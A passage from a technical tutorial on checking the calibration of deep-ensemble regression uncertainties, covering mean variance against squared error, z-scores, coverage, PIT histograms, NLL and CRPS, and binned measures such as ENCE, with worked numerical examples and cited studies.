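| Linear pool | 4.17 | 2.83 | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Quantile averaging | 3.50 | 2.83 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

D averages 0.67, so the linear pool's variance is too large by 1.33 and the quantile average's variance is too large by 0.67. Both combinations score better than any one forecaster, but someone who saw all three numbers would do better still, with a CRPS of 0.68. The members of a deep ensemble all see the same inputs, so their disagreement is usually a smaller share of the error than in this example.

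Leaving D out of the variance therefore removes only half of the excess when the members are calibrated. Knüppel and Krüger tested this change on forecasts of US inflation from two models, both of which predicted variances larger than their squared errors. Leaving out D significantly lowered the Gaussian NLL for forecasts two to five quarters ahead, though only by about 0.01, and made no significant difference for the next quarter.

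### Calibrated on average, wrong for particular inputs

The 2D result holds at each input, but the condition for a calibrated ensemble is about averages. The ensemble can meet it while being wrong almost everywhere. Suppose the members' squared error is 1.00 and D is 0.10 at every input, but the members' variance is 1.00 for half of the inputs and 0.60 for the other half:

| Inputs | Ensemble's variance | Ensemble's squared error | Coverage at 95% |
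|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1.10 | 0.90 | 97.0% |
| Second half | 0.70 | 0.90 | 91.6% |
| All | 0.90 | 0.90 | 94.3% |

The ensemble looks calibrated over the whole test set, although it is underconfident for half of the inputs and overconfident for the rest.

Averages of variances and squared errors also give most weight to the noisiest inputs. Suppose the squared error is about 100 for a tenth of the inputs and 0.90 for the rest. If the ensemble's variance is 1.10 at the quieter inputs, it is about 22% too large, but a variance only 1.8% too small at the noisy inputs would cancel this in the average.

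The disagreement may also be a poor guide to which predictions are worse. Knüppel and Krüger proved that D is uncorrelated with the squared error of the combined mean if the members' means and the outcome are jointly Gaussian, the means are unbiased, and the weights are nonnegative and minimize the squared error. Equal weights meet the last condition for a deep ensemble because its members are interchangeable. The Gaussian condition is less plausible across a whole data set, since the members usually disagree more where data are scarce and the errors are larger.

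Among inputs with the same noise, shared error and seed variance, however, D varies only by chance. If the members' means are Gaussian, this variation is independent of their average, and so of the ensemble's error. With five members it is also large, with a standard deviation of about 71% of the expected D. An ensemble whose variance is right on average for such inputs therefore predicts too wide a distribution where the members disagree more than usual and too narrow a one where they disagree less.

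## Checking calibration over the whole test set

Whether an ensemble is over- or underconfident depends on the noise variance, shared error and seed variance, which a user can't observe. Comparing predictions with outcomes on a test set shows their combined effect. The checks below start with two averages and end with scores for the whole predicted distribution.

### Which data to use

The test cases must play no part in training the members, correcting the variances or making any later choice, such as when to stop training, how many members to use or how to combine them. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, therefore advise keeping separate sets for training, correction and diagnosis. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, split each data set into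 65% for training, 10% for validation, 15% for correction and 10% for the final test.

*How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) points out that adjusting a single setting can make the intervals cover the right share of held-out cases. If the test set resembles those cases, good coverage there is to be expected and is little evidence of the method's quality.

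### Average variance against average squared error

The first check compares two averages over the n test cases, the mean predicted variance and the mean squared error:

MV = (1/n) Σ σᵢ²

MSE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − μᵢ)²

For a deep ensemble, μᵢ is the average of the members' means and σᵢ² is the total variance, including the disagreement between those means. If the ensemble is calibrated, the mean variance (MV) and the mean squared error (MSE) agree, apart from chance. If MV is 0.64 and MSE is 1.00, the ensemble is overconfident, and its standard deviations are about 80% of what they should be, since √0.64 = 0.8. With 1,000 independent Gaussian errors of equal variance, the MSE varies by about 4.5% from one test set to another, so a 3% gap could easily be due to chance.

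A few noisy inputs can dominate both averages. In the earlier example, the predicted variance was 22% too large at nine tenths of the inputs, but the averages hid this because the variance was 1.8% too small at the noisiest tenth. The average of (y − μ)²/σ², used earlier to detect collapsed variances, should be 1. Here it is 0.84, which shows the underconfidence. The ratio (y − μ)/σ is called a z-score.

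Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, applied both checks to nine published sets of predictions from chemistry and materials science, and the two checks gave different results for five of them. To allow for chance, he recomputed each statistic on many bootstrap samples of the test cases and took the range that held most of the results. He also simulated data sets with calibrated predictions, of which a 95% test should reject one in twenty. When some predicted variances were extremely large, comparing MV with MSE rejected more than a fifth of these data sets, while the z-score check rejected the intended share. When the errors had very heavy tails relative to their predicted size, both checks rejected about a third.

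Pernot recommends the z-score check, and it is the better default. Its weakness is that a single predicted variance near zero can inflate the average. An outcome 0.1 from the predicted mean with a predicted standard deviation of 0.001 has a squared z-score of 10,000, which alone adds 10 to an average over 1,000 cases. The largest squared z-scores are therefore worth looking at individually.

### Coverage at several levels

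The averages concern only the variance. Coverage also tests the shape of the predicted distribution. The table shows what to expect from Gaussian errors when every predicted standard deviation is wrong by the same factor:

| Level of the interval | Coverage, standard deviations 80% of the true ones | Coverage, standard deviations 125% of the true ones | Standard error with 1,000 independent cases |
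|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 60% | 1.6 points |
| 80% | 69% | 89% | 1.3 points |
| 90% | 81% | 96% | 0.9 points |
| 95% | 88% | 98.6% | 0.7 points |

The last column is the sampling error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the level and n is the number of test cases. At the 90% level with 1,000 cases it is about one percentage point, so a calibrated ensemble will usually cover between 88% and 92%. With 100 cases it is three points, and the measured coverage could easily be 85% or 95%. It is useful to check several levels because, relative to the sampling error, overconfidence shows most clearly at 95% and underconfidence at 80%.

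The formula assumes independent cases. Wind speeds at neighbouring stations on the same day depend on the same weather, so 10,000 such measurements give much less information than 10,000 independent ones. A trained model's errors are also correlated across test cases. Sluijterman and colleagues illustrate this with a line through the origin whose slope is estimated. A correct 95% confidence interval for the slope gives a band that contains the true line at every input or at none, so the share of inputs covered is either 1 or 0. Prediction intervals are less affected because each outcome adds its own noise. Still, the standard error in the table describes one trained ensemble on one kind of data, so judging the method requires training it again on other splits.

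### The calibration curve

Kuleshov and colleagues turn coverage into a curve. For each level pⱼ, they compute the share of outcomes at or below the predicted pⱼ-quantile:

p̂ⱼ = (number of cases with Fᵢ(yᵢ) ≤ pⱼ) / n

Here Fᵢ is the predicted cumulative distribution for case i. For a calibrated model, the plot of p̂ⱼ against pⱼ follows the diagonal. If the predicted standard deviations are 80% of the true ones, 9.4% of outcomes fall below the predicted 5% quantile and 90.6% below the 95% quantile, so the curve lies above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. For an underconfident model, the curve lies below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right.

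Plotting quantiles instead of central intervals makes it possible to tell a wrong width from a wrong centre. For example, a 90% interval covers 86% of outcomes if the predicted standard deviation is 11% too small or if the predicted mean is half a standard deviation too low. Half of the outcomes still fall below the predicted median in the first case, but only 31% do in the second.

Kuleshov and colleagues also reduce the curve to one number, the sum of the squared gaps (pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)². On eight data sets with 194 to 8,192 cases, deep ensembles scored between 0.027 and 0.242. Even a perfectly calibrated model has gaps on a finite test set. With a level at every tenth and n test cases, its expected score is 1.65/n. For the smallest data set, with about 49 test cases, that is 0.034, more than the lowest score reported. Predicted standard deviations at 80% of their true size contribute only 0.014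 to the score.

Dheur and Ben Taieb simulated this reference point. They trained single networks on 57 tabular data sets, measured the average absolute gap, and compared it with the gaps that perfectly calibrated models would show on test sets of the same size. They report significant miscalibration on 11 data sets after correcting for the 57 tests. But they also report p-values of zero for most of the data sets, which is inconsistent with a count of only 11, so the true number is probably higher.

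### The histogram of predicted cumulative probabilities

The value Fᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability integral transform (PIT) from the previous section. The calibration curve plots these values cumulatively, which makes small faults hard to see. Gneiting and colleagues suggest a histogram for large test sets, with 10 or 20 bins. For a calibrated model the bins are equally full. The table gives the expected number of outcomes in each of ten bins for 1,000 cases with Gaussian errors:

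| Fault | 0–0.1 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.5–0.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.8–0.9 | 0.9–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation 80% of the true one | 153 | 98 | 87 | 82 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 87 | 98 | 153 |
| Standard deviation 125% of the true one | 55 | 92 | 110 | 120 | 124 | 124 | 120 | 110 | 92 | 55 |
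| Mean too low by half a standard deviation | 37 | 52 | 63 | 73 | 83 | 94 | 107 | 124 | 149 | 217 |

Overconfidence makes the histogram U-shaped, because too many outcomes land in the tails of the predictions. Underconfidence gives it a hump. A slope means the predictions are biased. If the bins fill up towards the right, the outcomes are higher than predicted, and if they fill up towards the left, the outcomes are lower. The histogram also shows coverage. The eight central bins make up the 80% interval, and in the overconfident row they hold 694 outcomes, which matches the 69% in the coverage table.

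*The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) uses a Poisson distribution to judge whether a bin's count is unusual, with a mean equal to the number of cases divided by the number of bins. With 1,000 cases and ten bins, 95% of counts should lie between about 81 and 120. Even a calibrated model will have at least one of its ten counts outside that range roughly 40% of the time, so a single odd bin is weaker evidence of miscalibration than a smooth pattern across bins.

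The same histogram shape can have different causes. A U shape also appears if the predicted means are too high for some inputs and too low for others. If the outcomes have heavier tails than a Gaussian, a Gaussian prediction with the right variance gives a hump in the middle and extra outcomes at both ends. In Schulz and Lerch's simulation with skewed noise, the Gaussian networks could not produce a flat histogram.

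Faults can also cancel each other out in a calibration check. Gneiting and colleagues, building on an example by Hamill, simulate a forecaster who picks at random one of three wrong predictions. One has a mean half a standard deviation too high, another has a mean half a standard deviation too low, and the third has a variance of 1.69 instead of 1. The two biased predictions together create a U-shaped histogram and the wide one creates a hump, but combining all three gives an almost flat histogram. The calibration curve is never more than 0.0032 from the diagonal, which is too little to detect even with the simulation's 10,000 cases. The forecaster still scored worse than the ideal one, with an average NLL of 1.52 compared with 1.41 and an average CRPS of 0.61 compared with 0.56.

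### Mixtures and their Gaussian replacement

For the linear pool, the cumulative probability of an outcome is the average of the members' cumulative probabilities:

F(y) = (1/M) Σ Φ((y − μₘ)/σₘ)

*Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026) computes the PIT values of its deep ensembles this way, so that they evaluate the same mixture as the NLL. The formula also lets us measure coverage without searching for the mixture's quantiles, because an outcome lies inside the central 90% interval exactly when F(y) is between 0.05 and 0.95.

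In the example with five wind forecasts, an outcome of 12 has a PIT of 0.950 under the mixture and 0.955 under the single Gaussian that replaces it. A difference this small rarely matters. The difference is much larger in the earlier example of two clusters, with three means at 6 and two at 12. If the outcomes follow the mixture, only about 4% of them have a PIT between 0.4 and 0.7 under the Gaussian, compared with 30% for a calibrated forecast. The Gaussian's PIT histogram then has two humps with a gap between them.

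The mixture and the Gaussian have the same mean and variance, so the choice between them can't affect the comparison of MV with MSE or the average squared z-score. It does affect coverage, the histogram and the scores. With the two clusters and an outcome of 6, the NLL is 1.43 for the mixture and 2.35 for the Gaussian. One should therefore run every check on the distribution that the user will receive. The CRPS of a Gaussian mixture has a closed form, as Dheur and Ben Taieb note. Schulz and Lerch instead approximated their mixture with 1,000 random draws for each case.

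### Reading NLL and CRPS as evidence about calibration

Both scores reward accuracy, calibration and sharpness together, so a better score doesn't show which of these improved. The NLL of a Gaussian prediction at least splits into parts. Pernot writes the average over a test set as

NLL = ½ [average of z² + average of log σ² + log 2π]

where z is the z-score, so the first part is the calibration check described above.

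The next table applies the scores to two cases from the previous section, with Gaussian errors and the same variance at every input. In both, the members' squared error is 1.00 and the disagreement is 0.10:

| Forecast | Predicted variance | Squared error | Average z² | NLL | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident members | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.432 | 0.566 |
| Their ensemble | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.366 | 0.535 |
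| Calibrated members | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.419 | 0.564 |
| Their ensemble | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.376 | 0.537 |

Combining the calibrated members makes calibration worse, but both scores improve because the mean becomes more accurate. Combining the overconfident members does repair the calibration, but four fifths of the total NLL gain of 0.066 still comes from the smaller squared error. Correcting their variance to 1.00 without changing the mean would lower the NLL from 1.432 to 1.419, which is the other fifth. A lower NLL is therefore weak evidence that an ensemble is better calibrated than a single network.

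Published comparisons have the same ambiguity. Sluijterman and colleagues cite the paper that introduced dropout as a way to estimate uncertainty. In that paper, dropout's log-likelihood was as good as or better than that of two rival methods on all ten benchmark data sets, but dropout also had smaller errors on nine of them. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) gives examples in which the model with the better log-likelihood has the larger root mean squared error.

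The scores have sampling error too. Deshpande and colleagues put an interval of two standard errors around each model's average and call one model better only if the intervals don't overlap. For a calibrated Gaussian forecast, the NLL of a single case has a standard deviation of 0.71, so with 1,000 cases the interval is ±0.045. That test would not distinguish the overconfident members in the table from their ensemble, but it is stricter than necessary. Both models predict the same outcomes, so the difference in NLL for each case usually varies much less than the NLL itself, and it is better to test the average difference.

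A few cases with tiny predicted variances can dominate the average NLL. The outcome above with a squared z-score of 10,000 has an NLL of about 4,994, which adds 5 to the average over 1,000 cases. Its CRPS is about 0.1, which adds only 0.0001 to the average CRPS. Suppose this prediction comes from one of five ensemble members, the other four predict a standard deviation of 0.1, and all five predict the same mean. The ensemble's variance is then 0.008, and its NLL for the same outcome is −0.87. An ensemble can have a far better average NLL than a single network because it predicts larger variances for a handful of such cases, even if its calibration elsewhere is barely different. Reporting the CRPS alongside the NLL, and listing the cases with the worst NLL separately, reveals this.

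Wibbeke and colleagues compared calibration measures on 26 data sets and found that the measures often disagreed about the same predictions. A researcher who chooses a measure after seeing the results could therefore pick whichever one makes a method look successful. Wibbeke and colleagues recommend the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE), which the next section explains.

### A random uncertainty that passes the coverage test

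Levi and colleagues constructed a forecast that passes the coverage test at every level although its predicted uncertainty is unrelated to the data. The outcome y follows N(0, 1). For each case, the forecaster draws z from N(0, 1), independently of the input and the outcome, and predicts a Cauchy distribution centred on 0 with scale |z|. A Cauchy distribution is a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no variance.

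The proof takes three steps:

1. The predicted cumulative probability of the outcome is C(y/|z|), where C is the cumulative distribution of a Cauchy with scale 1.
2. The ratio of two independent N(0, 1) numbers follows exactly that Cauchy distribution, and using |z| instead of z doesn't change this, because y is symmetric around 0.
3. Applying a variable's own cumulative distribution to it gives a uniform result. The PIT values are therefore uniform, the histogram is flat and the calibration curve is the diagonal.

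The individual intervals are nonetheless arbitrary. The 90% interval is ±6.31|z|, and its coverage is 90% only on average over all draws. When |z| is 0.1, the interval runs from −0.63 to 0.63 and covers 47% of outcomes, and when |z| is 1, it covers practically all of them.

The example proves that predicted intervals can have correct coverage at every level even when the predicted uncertainty carries no information about the errors, so a wide interval doesn't necessarily mean that a case is difficult.

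The coverage test is still useful despite this counterexample, because an ensemble that fails it is certainly miscalibrated. The counterexample also requires the Cauchy shape and the distribution of the scales to fit the outcomes exactly. Levi and colleagues mention a version with Gaussian predictions, but its distribution has no familiar formula. A network with random variances would normally fail the test if its predictions haven't been adjusted. A misleading pass is a greater risk after someone has adjusted the predictions to give the right coverage, because this can make even random standard deviations pass, as a later section explains.

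A proper score also reveals the problem with the counterexample, provided there is a baseline to compare it with. The counterexample has an expected NLL of 1.90, compared with 1.42 for a forecaster that always predicts N(0, 1). It is therefore worth comparing an ensemble's score with that of a version that has the same means and one constant variance, fitted on held-out data. If the constant variance does as well, the comparison gives no evidence that the ensemble's varying widths are useful, however straight its calibration curve is.

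## Checking calibration among cases with similar predicted variance

An ensemble can pass the checks over the whole test set because variances that are too small for some cases cancel variances that are too large for others. Levi and colleagues proposed a stricter definition. A model is calibrated if, among the cases with predicted variance v, the mean squared error is v:

E[(y − μ)² | σ² = v] = v, for every v that the model predicts

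A model that meets this condition also passes the comparison of mean variance (MV) with mean squared error (MSE) over the whole test set, but a model can pass that comparison without meeting the condition.

### Sorting the cases into bins

Almost every test case has its own predicted variance, so there is rarely a group of cases that share exactly the same v. Levi and colleagues use groups with similar variances instead:

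1. Sort the n test cases by predicted standard deviation.
2. Cut the sorted list into K bins of equal size.
3. In each bin, compute the root mean variance (RMV) and the root mean squared error (RMSE).
4. Plot the RMSE against the RMV, with one point per bin.

The plot is called a reliability diagram. A calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal, an overconfident model's lie above it and an underconfident model's lie below it. The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average relative gap:

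ENCE = (1/K) Σ |RMVⱼ − RMSEⱼ| / RMVⱼ

Suppose an ensemble predicts a variance of 1 for half of the cases and 4 for the other half, and the actual mean squared errors are 2 and 3. The coverage figures assume Gaussian errors:

| Cases | Predicted variance | Squared error | RMV | RMSE | Relative gap | Coverage at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 83% |
| Upper half | 4 | 3 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 0.13 | 98% |
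| All | 2.5 | 2.5 | – | – | 0.27 (ENCE) | 91% |

MV equals MSE here, yet the ensemble is overconfident for half of the cases and underconfident for the rest. The average squared z-score reveals the problem because it is 1.375 instead of 1. With three groups, both checks can pass even though every group is miscalibrated. For example, if the predicted variances are 1, 2 and 4 and the squared errors are 1.5, 0.5 and 5, MV equals MSE and the average squared z-score is 1, but the ENCE is 0.28.

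The relative gap is larger for overconfidence than for equally severe underconfidence. The ENCE is 1 if every predicted standard deviation is half of what it should be, but 0.5 if every one is double. Underconfidence alone cannot raise the ENCE above 1.

Levi and colleagues applied the diagram to a network that draws boxes around objects in road scenes and predicts a Gaussian for each of a box's four coordinates. All four curves rose steadily, so the errors were larger where the predicted standard deviations were larger. But every curve lay above the diagonal, so the network was overconfident, and the ENCE was between 12.6% and 25.4%.

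Chance variation in a five-member ensemble's disagreement, described earlier, is enough to cause this kind of miscalibration. For example, if all inputs are equally hard and the members' means are Gaussian, the earlier ensemble whose variance and squared error both average 0.90 has an average predicted variance of about 1.05 in the top tenth of cases and 0.82 in the bottom tenth. Its ENCE is about 3%, although it is calibrated on average.

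### Why a constant prediction can score well

A model that predicts the same variance for every case doesn't help distinguish easy cases from hard ones, but it can still be calibrated. If the constant equals the overall mean squared error, the model satisfies the definition of calibration, because there is only one value of v to check. Its ENCE can also be near zero, because all the predicted variances are tied, so the bins are arbitrary samples of the test set with roughly the same RMSE.

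Levi and colleagues therefore report a second number, the coefficient of variation of the predicted standard deviations:

c_v = (standard deviation of the σᵢ) / (mean of the σᵢ)

A constant predicted variance gives a c_v of 0. The c_v is 0.33 in the example with variances of 1 and 4, and it was between 0.26 and 0.40 for the four box coordinates.

A large c_v alone is not evidence of quality. In a simulation, Levi and colleagues drew the predicted standard deviations at random between 1 and 10, which gives a c_v of about 0.47, higher than for any of the box coordinates. After they adjusted the predicted quantiles, the calibration curve for the whole test set was almost perfect, but the reliability diagram clearly showed miscalibration. A small c_v isn't always a fault, because the correct standard deviations are nearly constant if the noise is the same everywhere and the network has learned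 the mean well.

A model can also be better on one of the two numbers and worse on the other. In *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021) compared an ensemble of ten boosted-tree models with a single one on temperature forecasts. The ensemble had a better (lower) ENCE, 1.08 compared with 3.55, but a worse (lower) c_v, 0.39 compared with 0.55. To get one ranking, they took the logarithm of ENCE + 1/c_v, and the ensemble scored better. For well-calibrated models, though, this combined score depends almost entirely on c_v. At an ENCE of 0.05 and a c_v of 0.33, raising the ENCE to 0.30 has about the same effect as lowering c_v to 0.30. Reporting the two numbers separately is clearer.

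### What a calibrated model scores

Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ENCE above zero on a finite test set. In a bin of k cases with correct variances and Gaussian errors, the RMSE differs from the RMV by chance, with a relative standard deviation of about 1/√(2k). The ENCE averages absolute values, so these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. The mean absolute value of a Gaussian variable centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which gives an expected gap of

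√(2/π) · 1/√(2k) = 1/√(πk) ≈ 0.56/√k

With n cases in K bins, k is n/K, so a calibrated model's ENCE is about 0.56·√(K/n). Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, found this growth with the square root of the number of bins in simulations. With 5,000 calibrated cases, 36 bins were enough to produce an ENCE of 5%. Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, obtained the same constant of 0.56 for Gaussian errors, largely regardless of how the predicted variances were distributed. For errors from a Student's t-distribution with six degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, the ENCE of a calibrated model was about 0.004 + 0.779·√(K/n). These formulas give the following values:

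| Test cases | Bins | Calibrated, Gaussian errors | Calibrated, heavier-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| 2,000 | 50 | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 4.0% | 5.9% |

An ENCE of 6% could therefore come from a calibrated model or from one with a real fault, depending on the number of cases, the number of bins and the tails of the errors. Sampling noise affects the ENCE less when a model is badly miscalibrated. If every standard deviation is wrong by the same large factor, the calibration errors in all bins have the same sign, and the ENCE stays close to the true relative error until the bins become very small.

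Outliers cause a separate problem. Pernot examined an ensemble's predictions of the energies of 13,885 molecules from QM9, a standard chemistry data set. A few very large errors among the cases with the largest predicted variances inflated the RMSE of one bin. With few bins, that bin made up a large share of the average, and the ENCE followed the square-root pattern only above about 20 bins. Sorting by predicted variance confines extreme variances to a few bins but, as Pernot points out, does nothing about heavy-tailed errors.

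One alternative averages |ln(mean z²)| over the bins, where z is the z-score. Because of the logarithm, predicting half the correct variance counts as the same size of error as predicting double. A similar measure, based on the variance of z, was less sensitive to the QM9 outliers than the ENCE was. But on the nine chemistry and materials data sets from the previous section, the logarithmic version and the ENCE led to almost the same conclusions about calibration when cases were binned by predicted variance.

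### A test against a simulated reference

The 2024 study by Pernot sets out a test that anyone with a list of errors and predicted variances can run:

1. Choose K and compute the ENCE.
2. Keep the predicted variances, but replace each error with a random draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and that variance. Compute the ENCE with the same K. Repeat about 10,000 times and average the results to get the reference value.
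3. Compute a 95% interval for the ENCE from bootstrap samples of the real test cases, using a version of the bootstrap that corrects for bias.
4. If the reference value lies outside the interval, conclude that the model is miscalibrated.
5. Repeat step 2 with errors from a Student's t-distribution with six degrees of freedom, rescaled to the predicted variances. If the verdict changes, the ENCE can't settle the question without better knowledge of the error distribution.

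With 20 bins, the QM9 predictions had an ENCE of 6.6% and an interval of 4.5% to 8.5%. They failed against both references, 2.6% for Gaussian errors and 3.8% for heavier tails, because both fall below the interval. A data set on diffusion in materials had an ENCE of 9.7% and an interval of 7.4% to 10.1%. It failed against the Gaussian reference of 5.8% but passed against the heavier-tailed reference of 8.3%. Its z-scores were close to Gaussian, so the failure is more believable. The other seven data sets failed against both references, even though the original papers had already corrected the uncertainties.

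A deep ensemble predicts a whole distribution, either the mixture or the single Gaussian, so it is natural to draw the outcomes in step 2 from that distribution. If the check then fails, the predicted distribution is wrong in some way, but its variance may still be right. The heavier-tailed simulation helps to distinguish an error in the variance from an error elsewhere in the distribution.

Another test doesn't require choosing an error distribution. Pernot computes the ENCE for many values of K, fits a straight line against √K, and checks whether the intercept is zero, as it should be for a calibrated model. The QM9 predictions gave an intercept of 0.019 with an uncertainty of 0.003, which suggests a real calibration error of about 2%. However, the user has to decide which small values of K to leave out of the fit. All the points also come from the same errors, so an ordinary regression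 interval for the intercept is probably too narrow.

### Grouping by inputs instead of by predicted variance

A model can satisfy Levi and colleagues' definition without predicting the expected error for each individual example, although they claim that the definition captures this ability. Suppose an ensemble predicts a variance of 1 for every forecast at two wind farms with equally many forecasts, and its mean squared error is 0.5 at the first farm and 1.5 at the second. The overall mean squared error is 1, so the definition is satisfied, but the forecasts are underconfident at the first farm and overconfident at the second.

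Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, calls calibration across predicted variances "consistency" and calibration across input features "adaptivity", and shows that a model can come close to one while failing the other. He sorted the QM9 molecules into 100 bins and computed the average squared z-score in each, with a 95% interval. About 95% of the intervals should contain 1 if the model is calibrated:

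| Variable used for sorting | Share of bins whose interval contains 1 |
|---|---|
| Predicted uncertainty | 86% |
| Molecular mass | 60% |
| Share of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen | 62% |

The average squared z-score over all molecules was 0.96, close to the ideal value of 1. But it was around 0.5 for many of the molecules lighter than 120 daltons, so their predicted standard deviations were about 1.4 times too large. The reliability diagram did not show this problem, which would matter to a chemist interested in small molecules.

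The bins need to be large enough for the intervals to be trustworthy. Pernot recommends at least 100 cases in each, or about 1,000 if the z-scores have heavy tails, and suggests counting valid bins only when there are more than 10,000 test cases. If the inputs are images or graphs, one can sort by a summary of them or by the predicted mean. The predicted mean is riskier because it may be strongly correlated with the error, which can produce patterns unrelated to calibration. Random groups work poorly because they are unlikely to isolate the region where the model fails.

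Cases can also be sorted by the ensemble's disagreement D. If the predictions are underconfident where D is largest and overconfident where D is smallest, D varies more than the errors justify, as in the calculation with five members above.

### Comparisons of calibration measures

The ENCE is one of many calibration measures, and researchers disagree about which to use. Wibbeke and colleagues tested 13 of them on 16 real data sets, with 164 to 34,941 cases, and on ten synthetic ones without noise. The models were deep ensembles of five small networks, each trained on a bootstrap sample. They ranked the data sets from best to worst by each measure and compared the rankings.

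On the real data, the measures fell into two groups. The NLL, the CRPS, the RMSE and related measures gave similar rankings. Kuleshov and colleagues' score, which sums the squared gaps between the calibration curve and the diagonal, agreed with other measures based on bins or thresholds, and less closely with the ENCE. Some rankings from different groups were moderately negatively correlated. Wibbeke and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, but it is partly to be expected. Predictions can be accurate but poorly calibrated, or the reverse, so the CRPS and a pure calibration measure should rank some data sets differently.

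In their second comparison, they applied four recalibration methods to each ensemble and counted only changes of more than 3% in a measure. For nearly every combination of data set and method, at least one measure improved and another got worse.

For the last comparison they needed predictions with known faults. They took the real target values, simulated calibrated predictions by adding Gaussian noise of known size, and then introduced four faults:

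- They multiplied all standard deviations by 0.9.
- They multiplied the standard deviations by factors running from 0.9 to 1.1 across the cases.
- They multiplied all predicted means by 0.9.
- They multiplied the means by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and the standard deviations by factors from 1.1 to 0.9.

A measure passed if it got at least 3% worse. The ENCE usually passed, as did the Coverage Width-based Criterion (CWC), described below, and a measure similar to the ENCE that compares variances instead of standard deviations. In 100 repetitions of the fourth fault, the CWC was the most reliable of the three. Detection rates were lowest on the smallest data sets, which had 164 and 206 cases. Kuleshov and colleagues' score and the measures similar to it detected the first fault almost every time, but under the fourth they improved on about half of the data sets when they should have got worse.

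The 3% threshold is harder for the proper scores to reach than it appears. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, predicting 0.9 instead raises the expected NLL by 0.8% and the CRPS by 0.3%, because both are well above zero even for a perfect forecast. The ENCE starts near zero, so the same fault can double it. The third fault, multiplying each prediction by 0.9, is also ambiguous. Each simulated prediction is the target plus noise, so the multiplication shrinks the noise as well as adding a bias. The expected squared error falls whenever the target is less than about 4.4 noise standard deviations from zero. For those targets the forecast is more accurate on average, even though its variance is now wrong, so an improvement in the CRPS isn't necessarily a mistake.

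The CWC combines the coverage C of an interval with its average width W, expressed as a share of the target's range:

CWC = W · (1 + 1{C < λ} · exp(−η(C − λ)))

Here λ is the intended coverage and η sets the size of the penalty. Wibbeke and colleagues used 95% and 50. They note that the CWC depends on the choice of η, measures coverage at only one level, and can miss local errors that balance out. The formula also has worse problems. At a coverage of 95% the score equals the width, but at 94% it is 2.65 times the width. With 1,000 test cases, a calibrated model's measured coverage is below 95% about half the time, so chance alone can more than double its score. Intervals of zero width score 0, the best possible value, although they cover nothing. A proper score is a better way to judge width and coverage together.

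Wibbeke and colleagues recommend the ENCE because it examines cases with different predicted variances separately and requires neither η nor a confidence level. They describe it as having no hyperparameters, but the number of bins is one. Their results changed little with 7 or 15 bins instead of 10, which is reassuring for comparisons before and after a change on the same data. This doesn't answer Pernot's objection to the value itself, since going from 7 to 15 bins raises a calibrated model's ENCE by almost half. Pernot concludes that ENCE values should be compared only between data sets of equal size and with identical bins, and that validation against a reference is unreliable when the error distribution is unknown. The two positions are compatible if the ENCE is used to compare models on one test set and the simulated reference is used to show how much of the value is due to chance.

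In *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024) favoured Kuleshov and colleagues' score over the NLL, the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and absolute error, and the area under the sparsification error (AUSE). The AUSE measures how well the predicted uncertainty ranks cases by their error. It is calculated by removing the most uncertain cases step by step and comparing the average error of those left with what it would be if the cases with the largest errors were removed first.

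On test sets of 8 to 65,536 cases, Kuleshov and colleagues' score settled fastest, and all four measures had settled by about 1,000 cases. The score is also easy to interpret, since a correct distribution gives a value near zero. However, the study didn't include the ENCE, and a stable score can still miss poor predictions. In one experiment, the test data covered a gap in the training inputs. The ensemble's NLL was 36.4, compared with −1.6 for the true distribution, but its calibration score was only 0.0145. Its calibration score was worse, 0.0229, on data with two possible outcomes per input, even though its NLL there was only 0.81.

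Their rejection of rank correlation is less convincing. On data whose noise varied strongly with the input, they report a correlation of 0.03 even for the true standard deviations. It should be about 0.5 for noise of that form, so the reported value probably reflects an error in the computation. More basically, rank correlation and the AUSE depend only on how the predicted variances order the cases. Multiplying every predicted variance by 100 leaves both unchanged, so neither can measure calibration.

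Kuleshov and colleagues' score tests the shape of the predicted distributions averaged over all cases, whereas the ENCE tests whether the size of the errors follows the predicted variance, regardless of shape.

### What to report

It is best to choose the measures in advance. A report should include the reliability diagram, c_v, the NLL, the CRPS, and the ENCE with its interval, simulated reference, and numbers of cases and bins. It should also include at least one comparison across an input feature that matters to the user. Comparisons between an ensemble and a single network should use the same test cases and the same number of bins. Resampling the cases for both models together shows whether the difference in ENCE is larger than expected by chance.

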